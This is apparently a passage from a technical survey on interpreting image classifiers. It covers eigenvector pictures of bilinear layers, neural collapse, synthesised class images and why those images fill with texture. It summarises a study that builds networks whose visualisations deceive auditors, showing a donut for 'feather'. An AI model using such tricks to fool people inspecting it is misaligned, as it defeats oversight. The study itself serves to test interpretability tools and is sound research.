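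*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) moves the memories for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into feature space, as other prototype classifiers for photographs do, so the memories are no longer pictures.

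## Handwritten digits: reading a bilinear layer through its eigenvectors

In an ordinary network, a pixel's effect on a class score depends on which units are active, which depends on the rest of the image, so no fixed set of pictures describes the score exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided this problem with a layer that multiplies pairs of inputs instead of applying an activation function. The classifier is still nonlinear, but each class score is exactly a weighted sum of squared dot products between the image and fixed vectors, which can be displayed as pictures.

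### From two matrices to a sum of squares

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, $W$ and $V$, and multiplies their outputs element by element:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

If $W_a$ and $V_a$ are the rows for unit $a$, the unit outputs $(W_a \cdot x)(V_a \cdot x)$. The readout gives each unit a weight $u_a$ for each class, so the score of one class is

$$s = \sum_a u_a (W_a \cdot x)(V_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a u_a \left(W_a V_a^\top + V_a W_a^\top\right).$$

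Pearce and colleagues call $Q$ the interaction matrix of the class. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of the product $x_i x_j$. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, only the sum of their weights matters, and splitting that sum equally between the two entries makes $Q$ symmetric.

For 784 pixels, $Q$ has 614,656 entries, far too many to inspect. But a symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, directions that the matrix only stretches or flips, each by a factor $\lambda_i$ called its eigenvalue. With eigenvectors of length one, the score becomes

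$$s = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Take two pixels and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is $2x_1x_2$, so it is high only if both pixels are bright. The eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 1, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue −1, which gives

$$2x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

If both pixels are 1, the two terms are 2 and 0. If only one pixel is 1, they are ½ and −½, which cancel. Someone who saw only the first eigenvector would wrongly expect a single bright pixel to raise the score.

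The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because $v \cdot x$ and $-v \cdot x$ have the same square, so swapping light and dark in its picture does not change its term. In a weight image, by contrast, dark regions count against the class. An eigenvector's term is large if the input has ink in either the light regions or the dark regions, but ink in both cancels. Only the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term counts for or against the class.

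One eigenvector can therefore respond equally to a left-facing and a right-facing horse without responding to their two-headed overlay, which no linear template can do. If $v \cdot x_L = 1$ for the left-facing horse and $v \cdot x_R = -1$ for the right-facing one, both get the same term $\lambda$, while the overlay gets zero. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found something similar for the digit 1, where one eigenvector had a 1 with one slant in its positive regions and a 1 with another slant in its negative regions.

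The eigenvectors give one of many ways to write a score as a sum of squares. For example, $2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ equals $(x_1 + x_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$, so we could draw this score either as two single pixels or as their sum and difference. The digit networks have a matrix $E$ that turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers before the bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues compute the eigenvectors $v_i$ in this smaller space and draw $E^\top v_i$. These pictures are exact, since $v_i \cdot (Ex) = (E^\top v_i) \cdot x$, but the eigenvectors of the full pixel matrix $E^\top Q E$ would generally give different pictures of the same classifier.

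### Strokes, whole digits and the edges of clothes

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each digit, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue showed either a stroke typical of the digit or a whole digit. For 5, the first two eigenvectors marked the top bar in slightly different positions, and the next two marked the lower part.

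In the workshop paper, the digits 0, 2, 3 and 6 mostly appeared whole in the eigenvectors, while 4 and 5 mostly appeared as parts. But that paper ranked eigenvectors by their average response to images, which favours those showing whole digits because they overlap with more of the ink.

On clothing images, the top eigenvectors acted as edge detectors, for example around the gap between trouser legs. A filter that is light on one side and dark on the other barely responds to an even surface. At an edge, its squared response is large and is the same whichever side is brighter.

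Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tended to show strokes that would turn the digit into a different digit. For example, an image with ink along the pattern in the first negative eigenvector for 4 would most likely be a 9.

Looking at the positive eigenvectors alone is risky. In the workshop paper, the three images with the strongest response to the top eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The first negative eigenvector for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this response, as in the two-pixel example. Pearce and colleagues also describe a badly drawn 5 whose positive terms were about equally large for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative terms lowered the score for 5 the least.

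Eigenvectors can also blend similar templates together, because they have to be perpendicular. Suppose a score is $(a \cdot x)^2 + (b \cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit-length templates of a 7 with and without a crossbar, and $a \cdot b = 0.8$. The eigenvectors then point along $a + b$, which is a blend of the two 7s, and $a - b$, which is mostly the crossbar. Their eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Pearce and colleagues expect perpendicularity to cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large.

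Only a few eigenvectors per digit are needed to classify handwritten digits accurately. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, choosing those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, so about 100 pictures across the ten digits reproduce nearly all of the network's accuracy. The full paper reports a loss of 0.01% with "a handful" per digit, which would be a single test image.

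The pictures were also fairly stable. When the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 with the earlier ones (1 means the same direction).

### Noise during training

The readable pictures came from networks trained on noisy images. When networks were trained without noise, the eigenvectors had large values at scattered pixels near the border, where digits rarely have ink. Pearce and colleagues treat this as overfitting, meaning that the network has learned chance patterns in its training images.

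Noise helps because it discourages large weights on pixels that rarely vary. Without noise, a large weight on a border pixel that is black in nearly every training image does almost no harm during training and may help with a few unusual images. With random noise on every pixel, the same weight makes the score fluctuate for all images, so training shrinks it, much as a ridge penalty shrinks the weights of a linear classifier.

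The researchers compared five noise levels, the strongest of which left the digits heavily distorted but still recognisable. Accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% at the next two levels, and 97.2% at the strongest. The eigenvectors looked more like digits at each higher noise level, so the network with the most digit-like eigenvectors was also the least accurate, though the differences in accuracy were small.

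Other changes to training did less for the pictures:

| Change to training | Effect on the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| Noise in smooth patches | Did not stop the overfitting |
| Randomly switching off units (dropout) | Little effect |
| Shifting the digits by up to 7 pixels | Smoother, with copies of a pattern at several positions |
| Rotating the digits | Broader strokes |
| Blurring the digits | Slightly smoother; border pixels still stood out |

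The failure of smooth noise fits the idea that the weights act as filters. A filter can cancel smooth noise by subtracting neighbouring pixels from each other, as the lamp classifier cancels daylight, so its weights may not need to shrink.

In the workshop paper, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made the pictures less grainy, but in the full paper it mostly removed small eigenvalues and hardly changed the eigenvectors.

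### Checking the pictures against the network

Together, the eigenvectors describe the network exactly, but a few of them may not be enough to predict what it does on altered images. Pearce and colleagues tested this by building adversarial masks from the weights alone. These masks are patterns that make the network misread any digit they are added to.

Adding an eigenvector for 3 directly would also affect the scores of other digits, whose eigenvectors overlap with it. The researchers therefore took a set of ten top positive eigenvectors and computed a mask $m$ with $v \cdot m = 1$ for the chosen eigenvector and $v_j \cdot m = 0$ for the other nine. Adding $c$ times this mask changes the chosen term by

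$$\lambda\left[(v \cdot x + c)^2 - (v \cdot x)^2\right] = \lambda\left(2c\,(v \cdot x) + c^2\right)$$

and leaves the other nine terms alone. The masks lowered accuracy clearly more than randomly shuffled versions of them did, and more images were misread as the intended digit. This worked even on a network trained with noise.

The eigenvector for 3 looked like a 3, but its mask did not. Making the mask neutral for the other eigenvectors removes much of what the digits have in common, so the mask looks more like a filter. The experiment shows that the top eigenvectors matter to the network, but not that a person would guess the right mask from pictures of the eigenvectors.

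A second mask tests the eigenvector pictures more directly. Judging by its eigenvectors, a network trained without noise seemed to rely on border pixels. The researchers restricted a mask to pixels on the outer edge that have ink in fewer than 1% of images, and it still caused many errors, so the strange border pixels in the pictures reflected a real weakness of the network.

Another test used a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. The label was "true" if an image resembled one particular 1 or the negative of that image, and "false" otherwise. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target 1. This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule from weights, but this rule suits the method unusually well, because a squared dot product is the same for a pattern and its negative.

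In all these experiments, the researchers themselves judged whether the pictures were readable. They did not test whether the pictures helped other people predict the network's answers.

### Ordinary networks and deeper ones

The exact method requires a bilinear layer, which most image classifiers don't have. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) measured the accuracy lost by using one in small two-layer networks. The bilinear network reached 97.80% on MNIST, compared with 97.89% for the best alternative, and 84.61% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 86.81%.

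Their own activation function recovered most of the loss on clothing, reaching 86.16%. Its most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. But with an activation function restored, the sum of squares no longer gives the score exactly, so these pictures are only approximate.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer on MNIST and approximated it with a quadratic function. They chose the quadratic function closest to the network on artificial data with the same class means and covariances as the digits. This function explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, and its eigenvectors can be drawn in the same way. The picture for 3 was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 training steps. After that, the network began to overfit and artefacts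 appeared.

They also fitted a linear function, and its coefficients for the digit 3 looked like a 3 during the same period. This suggests that readable pictures depend at least as much on how the network was trained as on using squares. A direct test would compare the eigenvectors with the weight images of a linear classifier trained with the same noise, but Pearce and colleagues do not report one.

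The linear approximation also showed that people and networks can recognize digits in very different ways. Belrose and Rigg removed from each image the ten directions, out of 784, that the approximation uses. The original network's accuracy fell almost to chance, but people could still read the digits.

Deeper networks are harder to read this way because, with two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first. If each set has 300, there are 90,000 pictures per digit, and each further layer multiplies that number again.

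Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, studied a three-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers. After rewriting the weights in a simpler form, they found that products with a constant input made up about 90% of the size of the interactions in the first two layers. Because this made those layers nearly linear, the researchers could treat them as exactly linear and trace the top eigenvector of the last layer back to the pixels. The result for each digit looked like a typical example of it.

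This network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network of the same depth and 23% for a linear classifier. A single bilinear layer reached 83.8%. Squaring probably explains much of the improvement over the linear classifier, because house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light, and reversing the contrast flips the sign of a dot product but not its square.

The clean pictures did not explain every answer. One 3 looked rather like a 9, and its strongest positive feature belonged to 9. The network chose 3 only because many small negative terms lowered the score for 9. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks, where more layers interact, to be harder to read.

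*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to a language model, training quadratic forms on the internal activity of Qwen 3.5. One of these forms was positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts.

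## Images synthesised to maximise a class score in deep networks

Most image classifiers have many layers with activation functions between them, so nobody can trace their class weights back to the pixels as exactly as in a bilinear network. Researchers instead start from a blank or random picture and change its pixels until the score of one class is high. The resulting class image depends both on what the network has learned and on the methods used to keep the picture from turning into noise.

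### Class weights in feature space

A deep network's class weight has one value per feature, not one per pixel. For *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained an ImageNet network with 1,000 class weights of 4,096 values each. Arranging one class's values in a 64 × 64 square would produce a meaningless picture because the order of the features is arbitrary. Shuffling the features, and the weights to match, would change the picture without changing the classifier.

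We can still ask how the class weights relate to the features of real images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks that already classified every training image correctly. The features approached a simple arrangement, which they named neural collapse. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, describe it with four conditions, for classes of equal size:

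1. All training images of a class have the same features, equal to the class mean.
2. Measured from their common average, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
3. Each class weight points in the same direction as its class mean.
4. All the biases are equal.

The second condition fixes the angle. If $K$ unit vectors sum to zero and every pair has dot product $c$, then $K + K(K-1)c = 0$, so $c = -1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, the angle is about 96°.

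Under these conditions, the linear readout is a nearest-class-mean classifier. The distance rule's bias, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|c_k\|^2$, is the same for every class when the means have equal lengths. Multiplying a class weight by the covariance, which turns a filter into an activation pattern, changes only its length, because the features vary only between class means and equally in every direction that the means span.

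Koromilas and colleagues found that after ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the class means effectively spanned 57.1 dimensions, compared with 99 at full collapse. They explain that a network can reduce its training loss by making its vectors longer, without improving the angles between them. To fix this, they scaled all features and class weights to length one, dropped the biases, and compared each class weight with every image in a training batch. The class means then effectively spanned 99.0 dimensions, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.4% to 76.7%.

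They also trained networks to pull images of the same class together in feature space, and used the mean feature vector of each class as its weights. On all four image collections, this was at least as accurate as training a linear readout on the features.

However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not extend to test images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. A class weight is therefore at best an approximate prototype for new photographs. The paper also reports that stronger collapse in training sometimes went with worse test results. Collapse is not always harmful, though, since the networks of Koromilas and colleagues did better than ordinary ones on most new tasks.

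A direction in feature space can also respond to something other than its label suggests. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of ResNet50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, to detect 148 kinds of objects. For each object, they trained a second classifier without any examples of it, using photographs the first had wrongly accepted. The second classifiers detected the objects with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first. Much of the evidence must therefore come from things that accompany the object. Synthesising a picture for such a direction is one way to discover this dependence.

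### Climbing the class score

The basic method keeps the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that raises the score fastest. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update, which for a class score $S_k$ is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, the gradient is $J(x)^\top w_k$. The gradient therefore translates the class weight into pixels, but the translation depends on the current picture.

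Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and maximised $S_k(x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$, where the second term penalises large pixel values. For a linear classifier, the gradient of this expression is $w_k - 2\lambda x$, which is zero at

$$x = \frac{w_k}{2\lambda}.$$

For a linear classifier, the method therefore reproduces the weight image. A class image extends the weight image to deep networks and can have the same problem of showing a filter instead of a signal. Simonyan and colleagues' pictures were recognisable but combined several aspects of a class in one image.

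Researchers also have to choose between the score and the probability that the softmax computes from all the scores. The gradient of the log probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log P_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}.$$

Maximising the softmax probability of a class also rewards lowering the scores of other classes, so an image can reach a high dog probability mainly by looking unlike a cat. Simonyan and colleagues got less distinct images when they maximised the probability, so they used the class score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also preferred the score, but suspected that the softmax might just make the optimisation harder.

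Using the score also has disadvantages. As with weight images, adding the same vector to every class weight changes $S_k$ and therefore the class image, but none of the classifier's predictions, so part of what the image shows may not affect any decision. Raising one class's score can also raise another's even more, so the network may assign the finished image to a different class.

### What the constraints do to the picture

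Without further constraints, the ascent mostly produces fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues attribute part of it to layers that reduce the resolution of the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They compare several remedies:

| Constraint | What it removes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring | Fine noise | Weakens real edges too |
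| Randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the picture at each step | Patterns that work only in an exact position | Favours features that tolerate such changes |
| Preconditioning (taking smaller steps in fine detail) | Much of the fine noise | Makes the picture smoother from the start |
| Using a trained image generator | Most unrealistic content | Adds details that may come from the generator |

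Olah and colleagues precondition the gradient by adjusting the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, in units that make all frequencies equally strong in photographs. Since the strength of these components in photographs falls as $1/f$, one unit at frequency $f$ stands for a component of strength $1/f$. The gradient in these units therefore contains a factor of $1/f$, and converting the step back to pixels multiplies it by $1/f$ again. As a result, gradient ascent in these units multiplies each frequency component of the ordinary pixel gradient by $1/f^2$.

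For a linear classifier and stationary photographs, this has the same effect as multiplying the weights by the covariance of the pixels. The first step then produces the activation pattern instead of the filter, and activation patterns look smooth whatever the network has learned. The correspondence is looser in practice, because the optimiser Olah and colleagues used also adjusts the step size for each wave. Preconditioning doesn't change which picture has the highest score, but their optimisation was still improving when they stopped, so preconditioning may well have affected their final picture.

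Their full procedure takes 2,560 steps. Before each step, it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5° and shifts it again.

One class image may also show only one of the ways a class can look. Olah and colleagues rewarded differences between several images made together, which increased variety but sometimes added unrelated details, such as eyes. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) found that even six runs from the same starting noise gave different pictures. Its class images for "llama" contained diamond-shaped metal fences, which are common in photographs of llamas.

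The 2017 recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The class images had far more fine detail than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, makes this impossible. It describes each wave by its magnitude $r$ (its strength) and its phase $\varphi$ (where its crests lie), so that the picture is

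$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves. The magnitudes stay fixed at their average over ImageNet photographs, and the optimisation changes only the phases. The choice relies on earlier experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. At each of 256 steps, the network sees a random crop of the picture with some noise added.

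Fixing the magnitudes also gives every class image the same overall contrast and the same amount of detail at each scale, so an image for a plain white plate must contain as much fine detail as one for a hedgehog. MACO can partly hide the unneeded detail by making regions transparent where the gradient stayed small throughout the optimisation. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to show a misleading cue that the network relies on.

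On one network, removing the crops and noise from MACO raised the average class score from 5.05 to 11.7, but made the images look less like photographs of the class. The images MACO produces with crops and noise are therefore far from the highest-scoring ones.

Tests of how often networks recognise MACO's class images have given very different results. When Fel and colleagues made the images from a version of ResNet, six other classifiers assigned 82% to 97% of them to the intended class, compared with 20% to 64% of images made with the 2017 recipe. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made from ResNet50 itself. The networks and settings differed, so the figures are not directly comparable.

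Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, tried to make class images that a network processes like photographs. They started with random pixels and adjusted them until all classes were about equally probable, then raised the score of the chosen class while penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. They optimised the pixels directly, without preconditioning, and used much larger random changes than Olah and colleagues, including rotations of up to 180° and shifts of up to half the picture. A class image made this way has to score highly even upside down, so it can't show whether the network recognises the object only when it is the right way up.

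### Can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose class images have nothing to do with how they classify photographs. Suppose $F$ is the network's score for "feather" and $D$ is its score for "donut". They trained a detector $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and combined the three roughly as follows:

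$$A = \max(0,\, D - mE) + \max(0,\, F - m(1 - E)),$$

with a very large number $m$. For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals the feather score (if it is positive). For a synthetic picture, the second term is zero and $A$ equals the donut score. Synthesis starts from noise, so the detector outputs 0 all the way, and the class image for "feather" shows a donut.

The researchers did this for every class of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Replacing $D$ with a filter shaped like the Mona Lisa made that picture appear instead. They also found a method that needs no detector. Synthetic pictures usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that respond only above the highest activation seen for photographs. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy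 did not change.

An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on class images alone. Ordinary training may never produce circuits like those in these sabotaged networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unaltered Inception-V1. In each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two pictures, rescaled so that two photographs of the same class average 1 and two photographs of different classes average 0. Compared with photographs of the same class, class images made with the 2017 recipe scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, photographs of cats were about as similar to photographs of pizza as to the class image for a cat.

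Their third argument is mathematical. A class image is an estimate of the point where a function is highest, and Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a function's highest and lowest points does not generally allow reliable predictions elsewhere. This holds even for linear functions of more than one input. For example, with two pixels between 0 and 1, the scores

$$0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

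are both highest for an all-white picture and lowest for an all-black one. But if only the first pixel is white, they are 0.9 and 0.1.

The proof concerns maximisation without a penalty. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on pixel values would distinguish these two classifiers, because it would make the class images proportional to the weights. For a deep network, though, a penalised class image still shows a complicated function at only one point. The proof also describes the worst case. Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets have a similar limit, since two networks that agree on every test image may differ on a new one.

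Tagade and Rumbelow used the same rank correlation to test their own class images for 11 classes. They compared each picture with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class:

| Picture compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Their class image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| A photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

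Three examples made from ResNet-18 with the 2017 recipe scored 0.22 to 0.33, so the new method improves on it by this measure. But Tagade and Rumbelow chose the random rotations, shifts and scalings by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest correlation. They tuned the method on the measure used to test it, although goldfish was not one of the 11 classes.

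The comparison with an average also favours class images. A photograph's particular background and pose lower its correlation with the class average, so a picture that blends many typical features can be closer to the average than any real photograph. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the network processes the picture as it would a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient, and Tagade and Rumbelow did not address the sabotaged networks.

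Tagade and Rumbelow tested their class images by making predictions from them, which is a more direct test than checking whether the images resemble photographs. The class image for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, but with about 50 photographs per group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The class image for "mortarboard" had a much weaker face, and they predicted that adding a face would make the network mistake mortarboards for gowns. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 70.5%.

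### Newer methods

VITAL (Görgün et al., 2025) makes a picture's activations match those of real photographs of the class. In each channel of selected layers, it sorts both sets of activations by strength, then brings each of the picture's activations closer to the photographs' activation of the same rank. This discourages repeated patterns, since a photograph seldom activates a channel strongly everywhere. ResNet50 recognised 99.9% of the resulting images. CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures with captions, recognised 67% of them, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs.

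The basic version of VITAL doesn't use the class score, so replacing the class weights with random numbers wouldn't change the pictures it produces. The pictures therefore show what photographs of a class have in common inside the network, rather than what the readout uses to recognise the class. Neural collapse narrows this difference in the last layer, where class weights and class means nearly align, but VITAL also matches activations in earlier layers.

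*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) uses neither a trained generator nor reference photographs. It represents the picture as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and optimises them together. Each pixel in a coarse layer covers a large area of the picture and sums the gradient over that area, so broad shapes grow quickly and fine noise tends to cancel. The finished pictures have roughly the $1/f^2$ spectrum of photographs, although the method doesn't impose it.

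Fort and Whitaker applied this to CLIP, which maps pictures and text to the same feature space, so the vector for a phrase can serve as a class weight. Some of the pictures' appeal comes from extra phrases. They rewarded similarity to terms such as "volumetric lighting" and penalised similarity to "Optical Character Recognition", because the pictures otherwise tended to spell out the described object in letters. The penalty hides this tendency, which is informative about CLIP. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same layered method because pictures from unconstrained optimisation often depend on quirks of one model and carry over poorly to others.

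The older constraints are still used, often for directions other than class weights. *SALVE* (2025) combines penalties and random transformations to visualise learned features important for a class. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) uses MACO to check whether moving an image's features in the direction of a phrase such as "vibrant blue plumage" adds what the phrase describes.

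Other researchers now use diffusion models, which generate realistic images by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce images with a high class probability. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt can pass on only what words can express. They use the network's activation to guide the diffusion model directly, and draw many pictures instead of looking for a single maximum. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ is the activation, they sample from

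$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

This distribution stays closer to natural images than any other with the same average activation. A larger $\beta$ gives higher activations and less typical pictures. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on internal features of the vision model DINOv3, not on class scores.

We can work out what this approach would show for a linear classifier with $s(x) = w \cdot x$. If natural images followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the sampled pictures would have the same covariance and the mean

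$$\mu + \beta\,\Sigma w.$$

Realistic samples would, on average, be the mean photograph plus the activation pattern, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' method gives the weights themselves. The samples therefore share the weakness of activation patterns, because they include whatever tends to accompany a high score. If llamas often stand behind fences, a fence could appear in the samples even if the classifier ignores fences.

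## Why synthesised class images fill with texture

Class images for "beacon" contain many lighthouses and pieces of lighthouses, according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), although a typical ImageNet photograph of the class shows one lighthouse. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), describes class images for "bell pepper" that have several pieces of pepper scattered across them, and raises the question of whether the network learned the object's global structure.

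There are two possible explanations. The readout may reward repetition, so that many fragments score higher than one whole object. Or the network may recognise objects mainly by their texture, in which case a picture full of texture is a fair summary of what it uses. (Fine-grained static has a different source, the covariance of neighbouring pixels.)

### Averaging local scores

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, end with global average pooling. Before this step, the network has a grid of feature vectors $h_p$, one for each of $N$ positions in the picture. It averages them and applies the class weight to the average. Both steps are linear, so we can swap them:

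$$w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left(w \cdot h_p + b\right).$$

The class score is therefore the mean of local scores. Overlaying these scores on a photograph, usually without the bias, gives a class activation map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists this among the standard ways to show which areas of a picture count towards a class.

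Suppose the grid is 2 × 2, each position depends only on its own quarter of the picture, and the bias is zero. For the class "bicycle", a wheel has a local score of 3, a frame 2, a saddle 1 and an empty background 0.

| Contents of the four quarters | Class score |
|---|---|
| One wheel, three empty quarters | 0.75 |
| Wheel, frame, saddle, one empty quarter | 1.5 |
| Four wheels | 3 |

The class score is the mean of the quarters' scores, so the optimisation raises it by raising each quarter's score separately. The best content is the same for every quarter, so the class image repeats the wheel. Swapping the quarters leaves the score unchanged. If the network used the largest local score instead of the mean, one wheel and four wheels would both score 3, so repeating the wheel would not raise the score.

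Researchers also measure textures by averaging over positions. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, treat a texture as a random process with the same statistics everywhere, so one can estimate them by averaging over a single image. A network with global average pooling passes this kind of average to its readout, even when the picture shows a single object.

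The synthesis method can also add texture. MACO, for example, shows the network a different random crop at each step, so every part of the picture has to contain evidence for the class.

The argument is limited because a local score may depend on much more than its own patch. A feature's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect it, covers the whole picture in the last layers of ResNet-50. A wheel might therefore get a high local score only when it is next to a frame. The class score would still be the mean of the local scores, but four separate wheels might no longer score higher than a bicycle.

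Pooling also can't be the only cause of repetition. The survey's bell peppers came from CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet that has no global average pooling and uses separate weights for each position in its later layers. CaffeNet may repeat fragments because objects appear in different places in the training photographs. It therefore has to respond to a pepper anywhere in the image, and its responses to several peppers can add up.

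*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reduces the repetition by starting with a blurry object in the centre and then changing the central pixels more than those near the edge. This often gives one sharp object, but the procedure itself favours a single object, so this is weak evidence that the network favours one.

### Networks that see only patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks for which the pooling argument holds exactly, up to the size of a patch. They replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, so that each local score depends on a square patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. These networks, called BagNets, average the patch scores, so the arrangement of the patches does not affect the output.

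With 33-pixel patches, the networks ranked the right class among their top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. So a network can do well on ImageNet without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

In a BagNet, the effects of two changes to a picture add up if the changes are more than a patch apart. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would therefore give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. They did not synthesise class images, but their argument implies that such images would contain repeated fragments. A fragment can still have a shape, since a 33-pixel patch has room for an eye or a beak. For the tench, a fish that people hold up for the camera, the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers in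 front of a greenish background.

Brendel and Bethge then tested how closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets. They masked patches of a photograph one at a time, added up the changes in the class score, and compared the sum with the change from masking all the patches at once. The two values were close for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so the pooling argument explains less about their class images.

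They also scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that matches Gram matrices. As de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, explain, such a matrix has an entry

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

for every pair of features $i$ and $j$, where $F_{im}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $m$. The sum records which features occur together but loses their positions. VGG-16 classified 79.4% of the scrambled pictures correctly, compared with 90.1% of the originals, while people found many of them hard to recognise. The test probably favours VGG-16, because the method usually matches the features of a very similar network.

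### A cat with elephant skin

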